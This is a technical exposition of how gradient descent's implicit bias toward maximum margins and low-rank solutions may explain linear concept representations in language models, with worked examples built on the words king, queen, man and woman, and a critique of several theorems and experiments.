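A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by cᴸ. ReLU networks, whose hidden units replace negative values with zero, have this property if they have no bias terms. L is then the number of layers. The normalised margin of such a network is the smallest value of yₙΦ(θ; xₙ) divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ, where θ is all the weights and Φ is the output. Without the division, the margin could grow just because the weights do.

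Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, assume a network that is homogeneous of degree L in its parameters θ, a loss with an exponential tail, and a technical regularity condition. They also assume that the training loss at some point falls low enough to guarantee that the network labels every example correctly. From then on, under gradient flow, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. For the exponential loss, this smoothed margin is log(1/loss)/‖θ‖ᴸ, which differs from the normalised margin by at most log N/‖θ‖ᴸ for N examples.

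To see why it cannot fall, we can split the movement of the weights into an outward part, which lengthens θ, and a sideways part, which turns it. Outward movement raises the outputs by the same power of the norm that appears in the denominator, so it does not lower the smoothed margin. Sideways movement reduces the loss further and raises the margin. Because the margin has a finite upper limit, the turning must become very slow at some stages, when measured against the growth of the norm. At those stages the weights nearly satisfy the KKT conditions for minimising ‖θ‖² subject to yₙΦ(θ; xₙ) ≥ 1:

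θ = Σ λₙyₙ∇Φ(θ; xₙ), with λₙ ≥ 0, and λₙ = 0 unless yₙΦ(θ; xₙ) = 1.

Here ∇Φ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. In a linear classifier this gradient is xₙ, which recovers the sum of support vectors. Lyu and Li prove that any direction the weights approach repeatedly satisfies these conditions after rescaling. They extend the result to gradient descent with finite steps, but only for smooth networks, which excludes those with ordinary ReLU units.

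Convergence is again slow because the norm grows only like (log t)^(1/L). Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST handwritten digits. With a constant step size, the normalised margin reached only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 passes. When they increased the step size as the loss shrank, the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³, with a training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

Lyu and Li's theorem left open whether the weights converge to a single direction, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) ruled this out for homogeneous networks built from common layers such as linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers, by proving that the normalised weights travel a path of finite length and so must converge.

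Homogeneity excludes bias terms and the residual connections of transformers, which add a layer's input to its output. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes it to near-homogeneity, which allows deviations that grow more slowly than the output as the weights grow. Near-homogeneous networks can include residual connections, smooth activation functions such as GELU, and versions of attention without softmax. Once the loss falls below a threshold that depends on how far the network deviates from homogeneity, the normalised margin grows almost steadily and the direction converges. With a further condition on the gradients, the limit satisfies the KKT conditions for a homogeneous network that approximates the original when the weights are large. For smooth networks, these results also hold for gradient descent with any fixed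 step size, if the loss is already small enough for that step size. The theorem does not cover softmax attention or normalisation layers, both of which standard transformers use, because their outputs stay bounded however large the weights become.

*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) prove related KKT results for training algorithms other than gradient descent.

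Convergence is also slow in at least one nonlinear network. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied two ReLU neurons trained on two points, −1 and 1, with opposite labels. The best decision boundary is at 0. For almost every initialization that classifies both points correctly, gradient descent's distance from that boundary shrinks only like 1/log t. This is because the boundary's position is a ratio whose numerator tends to a constant set by the initial weights and whose denominator grows like log t. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to be no faster, since the same dynamics could arise in a part of them, but their proof covers only the two-neuron case.

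### A stationary point may have a poor margin

The KKT conditions guarantee the largest margin for a linear classifier, but only a stationary point of the margin problem for a nonlinear network, much as a zero gradient doesn't guarantee a minimum. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, show that the limit of gradient flow may not even be locally optimal. For two-layer ReLU networks, they construct a dataset on which gradient flow from random weights has a positive probability of reaching a limit that isn't locally optimal.

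A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the positive points are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), and the network has two hidden ReLU neurons. The second neuron starts with weights (0, −1), so its input is negative for both points, its output and gradient are zero, and it never changes. If the first neuron starts with weights (0, 1) and a positive output weight, it must classify both points alone and keeps pointing along (0, 1). To give both points an output of 1 with only this neuron, the network needs weights with a squared norm of 8. Using one neuron for each point would need only about 3.9. Even slight use of the second neuron would lower the norm needed, but gradient flow can't make this change because that neuron's gradient is zero.

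Vardi and colleagues also found cases with better guarantees. Gradient flow reaches the largest margin in fully connected linear networks of any depth. In two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, its limit is at least locally optimal if no hidden neuron's input is exactly zero on any training example.

### What the margin leaves open in the hidden layers

A margin depends on the outputs and the overall size of the weights, so maximizing it need not make a concept's vectors parallel in a hidden layer. In the earlier four-point example, a probe along the first coordinate labelled shape equally well whether the shape vectors were parallel or perpendicular. Gradient descent on those fixed vectors converges in direction to this probe. When each point is multiplied by its label, all four points have a score of 1 along (1, 0, 0) and their average is (1, 0, 0), so this is the max-margin direction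 for every interaction strength k.

Training a layer in between can change this. Ji and Telgarsky prove that in a deep linear network with binary labels, each weight matrix, divided by its norm, tends to a rank-one matrix, which has only one output direction. If we use the four vectors as inputs and shape as the label, the rescaled hidden vectors tend to s·v for some fixed vector v. Both shape vectors then point the same way, so α tends to 1 for any k, but colour also disappears from the rescaled hidden vectors. In language models, by contrast, researchers find that many concepts have their own directions in the same layer.

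Soudry and colleagues point out that many solutions can have the same maximum margin in nonlinear networks. They expect gradient descent to have additional biases that select among these solutions.

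## A proof in a simplified model of next-token prediction

The max-margin theorem concerns the weights of a classifier, so it applies to concept vectors only if they act as classifier weights. Jiang and colleagues showed that they do in a simplified model of next-token prediction. All concept vectors of one concept act as weights for the same classification problem, and gradient descent gives them the same max-margin direction. Under further assumptions, it also aligns them with the corresponding differences between context embeddings.

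### Concepts, tokens and contexts

The model uses the idealised language introduced earlier, in which each of 2ᵐ tokens stands for one setting of m yes-or-no concepts. A context fixes each concept as yes or no, or leaves it open, so there are 3ᵐ kinds of context. With two concepts, royal and female, the four tokens are "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes only royal, "She is a" fixes only female, and "I am a" fixes neither.

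Concepts may depend on one another. Suppose that when the context rules out no tokens, "man" and "woman" each have probability 0.40, "king" has 0.15 and "queen" has 0.05. A context removes the tokens that contradict it and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. After "She is a", the probabilities are 0.89 for "woman", 0.11 for "queen" and zero for the other two.

Contexts that fix the same concepts to the same values share one embedding f, and each token has its own unembedding g. Both come from lookup tables rather than a network.

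The data alone can produce linearity here. Suppose that in every context that leaves a concept open, the log-odds between its two values do not depend on the other concepts. Then a model with the right log-odds has parallel vectors for that concept within the span of those contexts' embeddings. But the four words break this condition, since "woman" and "man" are equally likely while "king" is three times as likely as "queen". In the simulations of Jiang and colleagues, concepts became linear even when the probabilities were random, which led them to study gradient descent.

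### The classification problem inside next-token prediction

After "She is a", the probability of "king" should be zero. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so widening the gap between the logits of "queen" and "king" always brings the model closer to the right answer. Let f₁ be the embedding of a context that specifies only that the next word is female, and f₀ that of a context that specifies only that it is male. Then f₁·(g(queen) − g(king)) must grow without bound, and f₀·(g(queen) − g(king)) must fall without bound. So f₁ must lie on the positive side of the concept vector g(queen) − g(king), and f₀ on the negative side.

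The same is true of g(woman) − g(man), with the same two embeddings. With m concepts, each concept has 2ᵐ⁻¹ concept vectors that share one problem of this kind. Jiang and colleagues write its loss as

Σ [exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀)],

where the sum runs over all concept vectors Δ of the concept. They leave out the rest of the next-token loss. Their justification is that a probability of zero requires an unlimited gap between logits, while every other probability requires only a finite one, so the zeros should dominate the directions of the concept vectors.

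Their Theorem 4 states that if the embeddings stay fixed and gradient descent trains the unembeddings on this loss with a suitable step size, the cosine similarity between any two concept vectors of the concept tends to 1. The proof uses the fact that each concept vector appears only in its own two terms of the loss, so the problem splits into a separate one for each vector. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, each vector then converges to the max-margin direction for its data. These data are f₁ and f₀ for every vector, so all the vectors converge to the same direction regardless of where they started.

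The loss can also approach zero without the concept vectors becoming parallel. Suppose f₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and f₀ = (0, 1, 0, 0), and let two concept vectors be s·(1, −1, 3, 0) and s·(1, −1, 0, 3). As s grows, the loss goes to zero, but the cosine similarity stays at 2/11, or about 0.18. Gradient descent can't follow this path because each step adds only multiples of f₁ and f₀, which are zero in the last two entries. The tendency toward parallel vectors is therefore an implicit bias of gradient descent in the strict sense.

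The theorem also depends on the data, because the vectors for a concept all solve the same margin problem only if some contexts fix that concept and leave everything else open. Suppose there are three concepts and every context fixes the first two. When the first concept is on, the vectors for the second must separate the embedding of (1, 1, open) from that of (1, 0, open). When it is off, they must separate (0, 1, open) from (0, 0, open). These are different margin problems, and their solutions need not be parallel. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this case with trained unembeddings in which g(110) − g(100) is parallel to g(111) − g(101) but not to g(010) − g(000). When they trained on all kinds of context, the direction for the second concept no longer depended on the first.

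### A missing condition in Theorem 4

The theorem assumes only that f₁ and f₀ differ. This assumption is too weak. The log-odds have no intercept, so any separating hyperplane must pass through the origin. If f₁ = (1, 0) and f₀ = (2, 0), then Δ·f₁ and Δ·f₀ always have the same sign, so no direction Δ separates the two embeddings.

The conclusion then fails. If a is the first entry of Δ, the loss is e⁻ᵃ + e²ᵃ, which has its minimum at a = −(ln 2)/3, or about −0.23. The second entry of Δ never changes. Two concept vectors that start at (0, 1) and (0, −1) end at about (−0.23, 1) and (−0.23, −1), with a cosine similarity of −0.90.

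The proof in the appendix applies the result of Soudry and colleagues without checking that the data are separable. The version published at ICML, a machine learning conference, has the same hypothesis and proof. A simple repair is to assume that both embeddings are nonzero and that neither is a positive multiple of the other. Two random vectors in two or more dimensions satisfy this with probability 1, so the omission affects the theorem's statement more than its use.

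### Training the embeddings as well

Real training changes the embeddings too. Even with fixed embeddings, the common direction of the concept vectors can differ from the direction of f₁ − f₀, the concept vector in the embedding space. If f₁ = (1, 0) and f₀ = (0, 3), the max-margin direction is (3, −1) while f₁ − f₀ is (1, −3), and their cosine similarity is 0.6.

Training the two jointly aligns them. Jiang and colleagues first consider just two vectors u and v with the loss L = exp(−u·v). A gradient step of size η adds ηL·v to u and ηL·u to v, which multiplies the sum u + v by 1 + ηL and the difference u − v by 1 − ηL. The sum keeps its direction and grows without bound while the difference shrinks, so both vectors turn toward the sum. Gradient descent reduces the angle between them even though lengthening them at a fixed acute angle would also increase their inner product. Jiang and colleagues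 prove that the cosine similarity rises at every step and tends to 1, if η is small enough and the vectors don't start in opposite directions.

Theorem 5 extends this to f₁, f₀ and all concept vectors of one concept. If these vectors are mutually orthogonal at the start and have the same length, gradient descent on the same loss makes the concept vectors parallel to one another and to f₁ − f₀, which means the concept has a matched representation. The proof in the appendix also allows the concept vectors to have a different length from the embeddings.

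The proof uses symmetry. At the start, every inner product in the loss is zero, so all terms are equal, and the updates keep them equal. Every concept vector therefore receives the same addition at every step. After t steps, each vector equals its starting value plus a common vector D(t). Since D(t) grows without bound, the starting values become negligible. The sum of the concept vectors and the difference f₁ − f₀ then reinforce each other as u and v do. Orthogonal embeddings are always separable, so the condition missing from Theorem 4 is satisfied here.

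The assumption about the starting point is demanding, however, because for m concepts it requires 2ᵐ⁻¹ + 2 mutually orthogonal vectors, and therefore at least that many dimensions. This is 66 for seven concepts and more than half a million for 20. Jiang and colleagues point out that random vectors in a high-dimensional space satisfy the assumption approximately, but their proof covers only an exactly symmetric start. They suspect that the assumption is unnecessary, because concepts also became linear in their simulations, which had only as many dimensions as concepts, too few to meet it.

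### How parallel the vectors are after finite training

Both theorems describe a limit, and a small case shows how far away it can be. Keep f₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and f₀ = (0, 1, 0, 0) fixed, and start two concept vectors at (0, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 3). Under gradient flow, the first entry a of each vector grows at the rate e⁻ᵃ, so a = ln(1 + t). The second entry falls by the same amount. With L = ln(1 + t), the vectors at time t are

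(L, −L, 3, 0) and (L, −L, 0, 3),

and their cosine similarity is 2L²/(2L² + 9). It is 0.83 at t = 100 and 0.98 at t = 1,000,000, and it doesn't reach 0.99 until t is about 1.5 billion. Training never removes the original difference between the vectors. It only adds a shared part that slowly outgrows the difference.

The size of the starting vectors therefore matters a great deal. For a starting length r, the 9 in the formula becomes r²:

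| Time t | Total loss | Cosine for r = 1 | Cosine for r = 3 | Cosine for r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 10⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The loss is the same in all three cases, so a low loss alone doesn't tell us how parallel the concept vectors have become.

Training the embeddings as well makes the vectors align more slowly in this example. From the same start with r = 3, gradient flow on all four vectors gives a cosine similarity of only about 0.39 at t = 100 and 0.64 at t = 1,000,000, although the loss falls faster. The inner products still grow roughly like log t, but both vectors in each product can now grow, so each lengthens only like the square root of log t. The concept vectors therefore stay shorter, and their starting values make up a larger share of them.

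### The simulations

For their simulations, Jiang and colleagues generated random dependencies between concepts and drew each conditional probability uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7. They sampled combinations of concept values, hid some values at random, and trained the model to predict the full combination from the rest. They used cross-entropy loss and stochastic gradient descent, estimating each gradient from a random batch of 100 examples. The model therefore learned all concepts at once under the full loss, whereas the theorems treat one concept and part of the loss.

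With 3 to 7 concepts and every kind of context, the average cosine similarity between unembedding concept vectors of one concept was between 0.97 and 0.997. Jiang and colleagues then made the data less complete. In one set of runs, they allowed only 50 or 100 patterns of hidden values out of 1,024. In another, some combinations of concepts had no token, as happens in real languages. The columns below give average cosine similarities among concept vectors of the same concept, within each space and between the two:

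| Simulation | Unembeddings | Embeddings | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 concepts, complete | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 7 concepts, complete | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 10 concepts, up to 50 patterns | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, up to 100 patterns | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.934 |
| 10 concepts, missing tokens and contexts | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, missing tokens and contexts | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

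Unembeddings stayed close to parallel throughout, but embeddings did not when tokens were missing. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the larger problems may have needed more training, or that the missing tokens may have interfered by adding zero probabilities. A missing token has probability zero in every context, so it pushes vectors apart for reasons unrelated to any single concept. Reducing the number of dimensions below the number of concepts made the vectors only slightly less parallel.

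These results show that concepts become linear under much weaker conditions than the theorems require, but not how much of this is due to gradient descent. The loss and the small number of dimensions could also have contributed in the same runs, and Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the trained vectors with other solutions of equally low loss. The Adam optimizer also produced a similar pattern.

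### Why different concepts end up at right angles

In LLaMA-2, as in the simulations, the vectors for different concepts were nearly orthogonal. Jiang and colleagues explain this with Theorem 7, which concerns two concepts that are unconnected in the dependency graph. If every combination of concepts has a positive probability and the model has learned the relevant nonzero probabilities exactly, then a concept vector for one concept in the unembedding space is orthogonal to the change in a context's embedding that results from also fixing the other concept.

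The four words illustrate why. "King" is three times as likely as "queen" both when the context fixes no concept (0.15 against 0.05) and after "The ruler of a kingdom is a" (0.75 against 0.25). Fixing royal leaves the log-odds of "queen" against "king" unchanged, so the inner product of g(queen) − g(king) with the change in the embedding must be zero.

Yet royal and female are not independent in this example. The theorem's conclusion still holds because each token fixes every concept, so a context that agrees with both tokens rescales their probabilities by the same factor. The theorem therefore doesn't need to assume that the two concepts are unconnected. This may also help explain why the simulations produced nearly right angles even between concepts that depended on each other. Jiang and colleagues instead suggest that concept vectors become very long while the inner products between different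 concepts stay small, so the cosines approach zero.

Theorem 7 relates unembeddings to embeddings. To conclude that the unembedding concept vectors of two concepts are orthogonal to each other, Jiang and colleagues also assume that both concepts have matched representations. Dependence causes a problem here, because g(queen) − g(king) and g(woman) − g(man) cannot be exactly parallel. With the probabilities above, the embedding of the fully open context must have an inner product of −ln 3, or about −1.1, with the first difference and zero with the second. A model can only make them nearly parallel, with concept vectors so long that a log-odds of 1.1 hardly affects their direction.

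The orthogonality result depends little on the optimizer, because Theorem 7 holds for any model with the right probabilities, however it was trained. It depends on gradient descent only through the matched representations, which Theorem 5 derives for a single concept.

Near-right angles in a real model are also weak evidence for the theory. Lee and colleagues cite Golechha and Nandi's finding that even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces. In the 4,096 dimensions of the LLaMA-2 model that Jiang and colleagues tested, the cosine similarity of two random vectors is typically about 0.016.

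### Tests in LLaMA-2

A more distinctive prediction of Theorem 5 is that the concept vectors of contexts should align with those of tokens. To test it, Jiang and colleagues took matching sentences from the French and Spanish versions of books, and did the same for three other language pairs. For each pair, they averaged the difference between the embeddings of the two versions over a random sample of sentences, then compared the result with the average unembedding concept vector for each of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues had used.

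For French–Spanish contexts, the four most similar concepts were all translation concepts. But the highest cosine similarity in the chart was only about 0.35, compared with 0.97 or more in the complete simulations. The test also used absolute values, so it couldn't show whether the two vectors pointed in the same direction, as the definition of a matched representation requires, or in opposite directions.

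The other test used Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and the same sentence with "heavy". Jiang and colleagues compared the difference between the contexts with the difference between the tokens that distinguish them. The average similarity was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for non-matching ones, with maxima of 0.161 and 0.081. The theory predicts the higher average for matching pairs, but their vectors were still close to perpendicular.

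Some schemas aligned better with one of the 27 concepts. The three highest similarities were between 0.30 and 0.31. Two of them linked small⇒big with a pair of sentences about width or height, as one would hope. The third linked male⇒female with a pair that ended in "woman" and "baby". Jiang and colleagues consider this reasonable because all of these words describe people, but the two sentences don't differ in gender as a counterfactual pair should. These are the best matches among many comparisons, so they are weak evidence about the typical case.

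Jiang and colleagues attribute the low values to the complexity of natural language, and add that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension. Both explanations are plausible. The finite-time example suggests a third, since vectors can remain far from parallel long after the loss has become small. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations. They can't show that gradient descent caused the alignment either, because the loss and the regularities of text could also have produced it.

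### What the theorems leave unproved

In the conference abstract, Jiang and colleagues attribute linearity to the loss and gradient descent's implicit bias. Their theorems establish this for one concept at a time and for part of the loss. In the full loss, the softmax couples all tokens, so the problem can't be separated by counterfactual pair. Each token also belongs to several pairs, so a step that moves "queen" away from "king" also changes g(queen) − g(woman), a concept vector for royal. Jiang and colleagues argue that zero probabilities mostly determine the directions, but they don't prove that one concept stays aligned while the model learns all the others.

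The lookup tables are a further simplification. In a table, a gradient step on the embedding of "She is a" doesn't change the embeddings of other kinds of context. A transformer computes every embedding with the same weights, so a step on one context changes the others too. The symmetry behind Theorem 5 may not hold under these shared updates, and the proof doesn't bound how far the result could be off if it fails. Jiang and colleagues describe linear structure as independent of the architecture, but they are extrapolating from a model that consists only of lookup tables and a softmax.

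Real tokens also don't correspond one to one to combinations of concepts. "Queen" can be a monarch, a chess piece or a bee, and many combinations have no word. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a later theoretical paper, allows one concept to correspond to several tokens. Its result instead requires the probabilities of the concepts given a token to change slowly from one token to the next, an assumption the paper acknowledges is hard to verify in practice.

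*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) drops the restriction to yes-or-no concepts, so a concept such as topic can take many values. In its model, the representations learned through next-token prediction are approximately a linear mixture of the concepts' log-probabilities given the context. This kind of linearity describes how an embedding depends on the probabilities of each concept's values, whereas Theorems 4 and 5 describe the direction that gradient descent gives to the difference between two tokens.

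## Margins and low rank across the whole logit matrix

Jiang and colleagues argued without proof that zero probabilities dominate the directions of the concept vectors. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) proves a version of this claim for the full loss, with all contexts and tokens at once, if the embeddings stay fixed. When the embeddings can change too, training also tends toward low-rank logit matrices.

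### Tokens that follow a context and tokens that never do

The same context can occur many times in a corpus with different continuations. After "She is excellent at her role as a", the next word may be "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother", but not "run". Each distinct context therefore has a set of allowed tokens, those that follow it at least once in the corpus, and each allowed token has a frequency. The loss approaches its lowest possible value, the entropy of these frequencies, only if the model's probabilities approach the frequencies for allowed tokens and zero for all other tokens. As in the simplified model of Jiang and colleagues, matching the frequencies requires only finite gaps between logits, while driving the other probabilities to zero requires gaps that grow without bound.

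Thrampoulidis trains only the unembeddings, by gradient descent with a small constant step size, and proves that they split into two orthogonal parts. One part converges to finite values that give the right log-odds between the tokens allowed in each context. The other part grows without bound, and its direction converges to that of the smallest weights (by sum of squares) that give every context's allowed tokens equal logits, at least 1 above the logit of any other token. If every context allows only one token, this is the multiclass max-margin theorem. The growing part eventually outweighs the finite one, so the limiting direction of the unembeddings depends on which tokens can follow a context, not on how often they do.

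The theorem assumes that some weights meet both requirements. Two contexts with the same embedding but different frequencies would violate this assumption. The assumption holds if the embeddings are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as distinct contexts. Language models have thousands of dimensions and far more contexts than that. A finite corpus also leaves out many plausible continuations, so the set of allowed tokens after a rare context partly reflects chance.

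### From fixed embeddings to the nuclear norm

In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) let the embeddings vary freely, with one vector for each distinct context and no network that computes them. The logit matrix is L = GF, where the rows of G are the unembeddings and the columns of F are the embeddings. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty on the squared size of all weights, (λ/2)(‖G‖² + ‖F‖²), and study the best solution as λ goes to zero.

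The singular value decomposition of L shows the effect of this penalty. It expresses L as a sum of matrices, each the product of a pattern over tokens, a pattern over contexts and a positive strength σ, the singular value. Each pattern has length 1, the token patterns are orthogonal to one another, and so are the context patterns. The number of terms is the rank of L. To produce one term, G must contain its token pattern with some weight a and F its context pattern with some weight b, where ab = σ. The penalty ½(a² + b²) is smallest when a = b = √σ, where it equals σ. The smallest penalty for producing a logit matrix is therefore the sum of its singular values, called the nuclear norm. Minimising this norm tends to set small singular values to zero, much as minimising a sum of absolute values tends to set some of them to zero.

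Zhao and colleagues prove that if the model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, the logit matrix grows without bound as λ goes to zero. Its direction approaches that of a matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that satisfy Thrampoulidis's conditions. These require allowed tokens to have equal logits that exceed the logits of the other tokens by at least 1. As with fixed embeddings, a finite part of the logits reproduces the frequencies. Contexts that allow the same tokens end up with embeddings in the same direction, even if the frequencies differ.

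Zhao and colleagues compared these predictions with a four-layer, 128-dimensional transformer trained on simplified children's stories, with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. They trained it until the loss was within about 10⁻⁴ of its minimum. The pattern of cosines among its vectors closely resembled the predicted one. This suggests that free embeddings can stand in for a transformer on a task this small, where the dimension exceeds the vocabulary size. In large language models, the vocabulary is much larger than the dimension, and training stops well before the loss gets this close to its minimum.

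### King, queen, man and woman

Suppose there are four contexts. "Royal" allows "king" and "queen", "common" allows "man" and "woman", "male" allows "king" and "man", and "female" allows "queen" and "woman". We write 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, then subtract the average of each column, which is ½:

| | Royal | Common | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
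| queen | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| man | −½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| woman | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |

This table has rank two. One term of its singular value decomposition has the token pattern ½(1, 1, −1, −1), which separates royal words from common ones, and the context pattern (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2. The other has the token pattern ½(1, −1, 1, −1), which separates male words from female ones, and the context pattern (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2. Both terms have singular value √2.

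The centred table always satisfies the margin conditions, but it doesn't always have the smallest nuclear norm. Zhao and colleagues show that it does if the entry of every disallowed token is negative after we set all nonzero singular values to 1 and multiply the patterns together again. Here these entries are all about −0.35, so the centred table is the solution.

Giving each factor the square root of the strength yields the unembeddings, up to a rotation:

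king = (0.59, 0.59), queen = (0.59, −0.59), man = (−0.59, 0.59), woman = (−0.59, −0.59).

So king − queen = man − woman = (0, 1.19), and the parallelism score is 1. In the embedding space, male − female is (0, 1.68), which points the same way, so gender has a matched representation as Jiang and colleagues define it. The same is true of royalty, along the first coordinate.

The parallelism depends heavily on the table. Adding a fifth context, "The strongest chess piece is the", which allows only "queen", lowers the cosine similarity between king − queen and man − woman to 0.82. In this context, the solution places "king" and "woman" 1 below "queen", and "man" 1.61 below. A matrix of rank two would have to place "man" 2 below, because "man" lies opposite "queen" in the plane of royalty and gender. The solution is a compromise with a small third singular value. The centred table fails the test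 here, and using its decomposition would give a cosine similarity of 0.53. Zhao and colleagues propose the centred table as an approximation for when the exact solution takes too much computation, but the approximation can be rough, as it is in this example.

In this example, nearly all of the parallelism comes from the sets of allowed tokens and the margin rather than from the low-rank bias. If the context embeddings are fixed at right angles to one another with equal lengths, no low-rank bias acts on them, and Thrampoulidis's theorem applies. The cosine similarity is then 1 for the four contexts and 0.82 for the five, the same to two decimals as with free embeddings.

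### What the weight penalty does and what initialization fixes

The nuclear-norm theorem describes the best solution as the penalty vanishes, not the result of gradient descent without a penalty. For linear classifiers, work by Rosset and colleagues and by Soudry and colleagues showed that the two have the same direction. Zhao and colleagues use the penalty as a stand-in for gradient descent here too, but they call this heuristic because the problem is not convex when both factors vary.

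The four words show what the penalty removes. If each unembedding has a third entry, k/2 for "king" and "woman" and −k/2 for "queen" and "man", and every context embedding has a zero there, the logits don't change. But king − queen becomes (0, a, k) and man − woman becomes (0, a, −k), where a is the part that affects the logits, so their cosine similarity is (a² − k²)/(a² + k²). The interaction ratio is k²/a². A penalty of any strength makes the third entry decay to zero, because the entry increases the penalty without improving the predictions.

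Without the penalty, gradient flow from this symmetric start can only increase a and never changes the third entry. Suppose the two allowed tokens are equally frequent in each context, the two factors start with equal weights, and k = 1. The cosine similarity is then 0.73 when the model gives disallowed tokens a total probability of 1%, 0.86 at 0.01% and 0.90 at 0.0001%. In this example, gradient descent has the same limit as with the penalty but approaches it slowly.

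The third entry stays constant because of a general conservation law. Let R be the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Gradient flow changes G at the rate −RFᵀ and F at the rate −GᵀR. The matrices FFᵀ and GᵀG then both change at the rate −(GᵀRFᵀ + FRᵀG), so their difference

C = FFᵀ − GᵀG

never changes, whatever the loss or the data. In the example, the entry of C for the third dimension is −k².

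Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) use this law in *From Plato to Aristotle* to show how initialization selects among solutions with the same loss. They study a linear autoencoder, which turns an input into features with one matrix and reconstructs the input from those features with another. If the features undergo an invertible linear transformation and the second matrix undoes it, the reconstruction stays the same.

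In one dimension, let the feature be e·x and the reconstruction w·e·x. Perfect reconstruction requires only we = 1, but gradient flow preserves λ = e² − w². Substituting w = 1/e gives

e² = (λ + √(λ² + 4))/2,

and Shi and colleagues prove that the same function relates the eigenvalues of the conserved matrix to the stretching of the features in any number of dimensions. Suppose a network has two features, one starting at e = 2 and w = 1 and the other at e = 1 and w = 2. They end with e² = 3.30 and e² = 0.30. The perpendicular inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) then have features with a cosine similarity of 0.83, although the network reconstructs both perfectly. If all the starting values are a hundred times smaller, the cosine is close to zero.

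More data doesn't remove this dependence. Shi and colleagues prove that two runs with independent random starts almost surely have a centred kernel alignment below 1. This similarity score equals 1 only if two representations have the same geometry up to rotation, shift and uniform scaling. Weight decay, the penalty discussed above, removes the difference between runs on the same data, as does using the same matrix, transposed, for both steps. Training with finite step sizes or with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, doesn't conserve C exactly. Preregistered experiments confirmed the main predictions for linear autoencoders, but results on trained networks outside the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of them.

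The effect of initialization on concept vectors depends on the loss. Under squared error, the factors stop growing, so a large initial imbalance C permanently affects the cosines between vectors that aren't exactly parallel. Under cross-entropy with disallowed tokens, the factors grow without bound, so the fixed C matters less and less.

### Small starts and growth in order of strength

If both factors start near zero, C is near zero, and training builds up the logit matrix in stages. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives these stages for a linear network with one hidden layer, trained with squared error to predict the properties of items such as a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The paper assumes small random weights, a small learning rate and uncorrelated inputs. The singular value decomposition of the correlations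 between items and properties then splits the problem into independent parts. One part separates animals from plants, another birds from fish, and another flowers from trees.

Let s be the strength of one part in the data and a(t) its strength in the network. Both layers must contain the part, each with weight √a, so its growth rate is proportional to a itself:

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

A part that starts near zero grows slowly at first, then exponentially, and levels off at s. This takes roughly (1/s)·ln(s/ε) for a starting value of ε, so stronger parts appear earlier. If one matrix maps items directly to properties, the equation is da/dt = s − a, and all parts approach their final values at the same relative rate. A single matrix can express every function that a product of two matrices can, so this difference comes only from training.

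To see the stages in the four-word table, suppose there are four contexts of the royal kind and four of the common kind, but still one male and one female context. Royalty then has a strength of 2.83 and gender 1.41. If we fit the centred table with squared error from a starting value of 0.001, the equations give these percentages of the final strength:

| Time | Royalty, two factors | Gender, two factors | Either, single matrix |
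|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 63% |
| 2 | 97% | 17% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 77% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 98% | 98% |

At time 2, the model with two factors has learned a table that is almost rank one, in which "king" and "queen" are still close together. Stopping training there would give a low-rank solution without any penalty on rank.

Adding more matrices to the product separates the stages further. With N factors, each containing the part with weight a^(1/N), a grows at the rate N·a^(2−2/N)·(s − a). When royalty has reached half its final strength, gender has reached 3.6% of its final strength with two factors and about 0.5% with three. Depth therefore strengthens the low-rank bias even in a linear network, if training starts from small weights.

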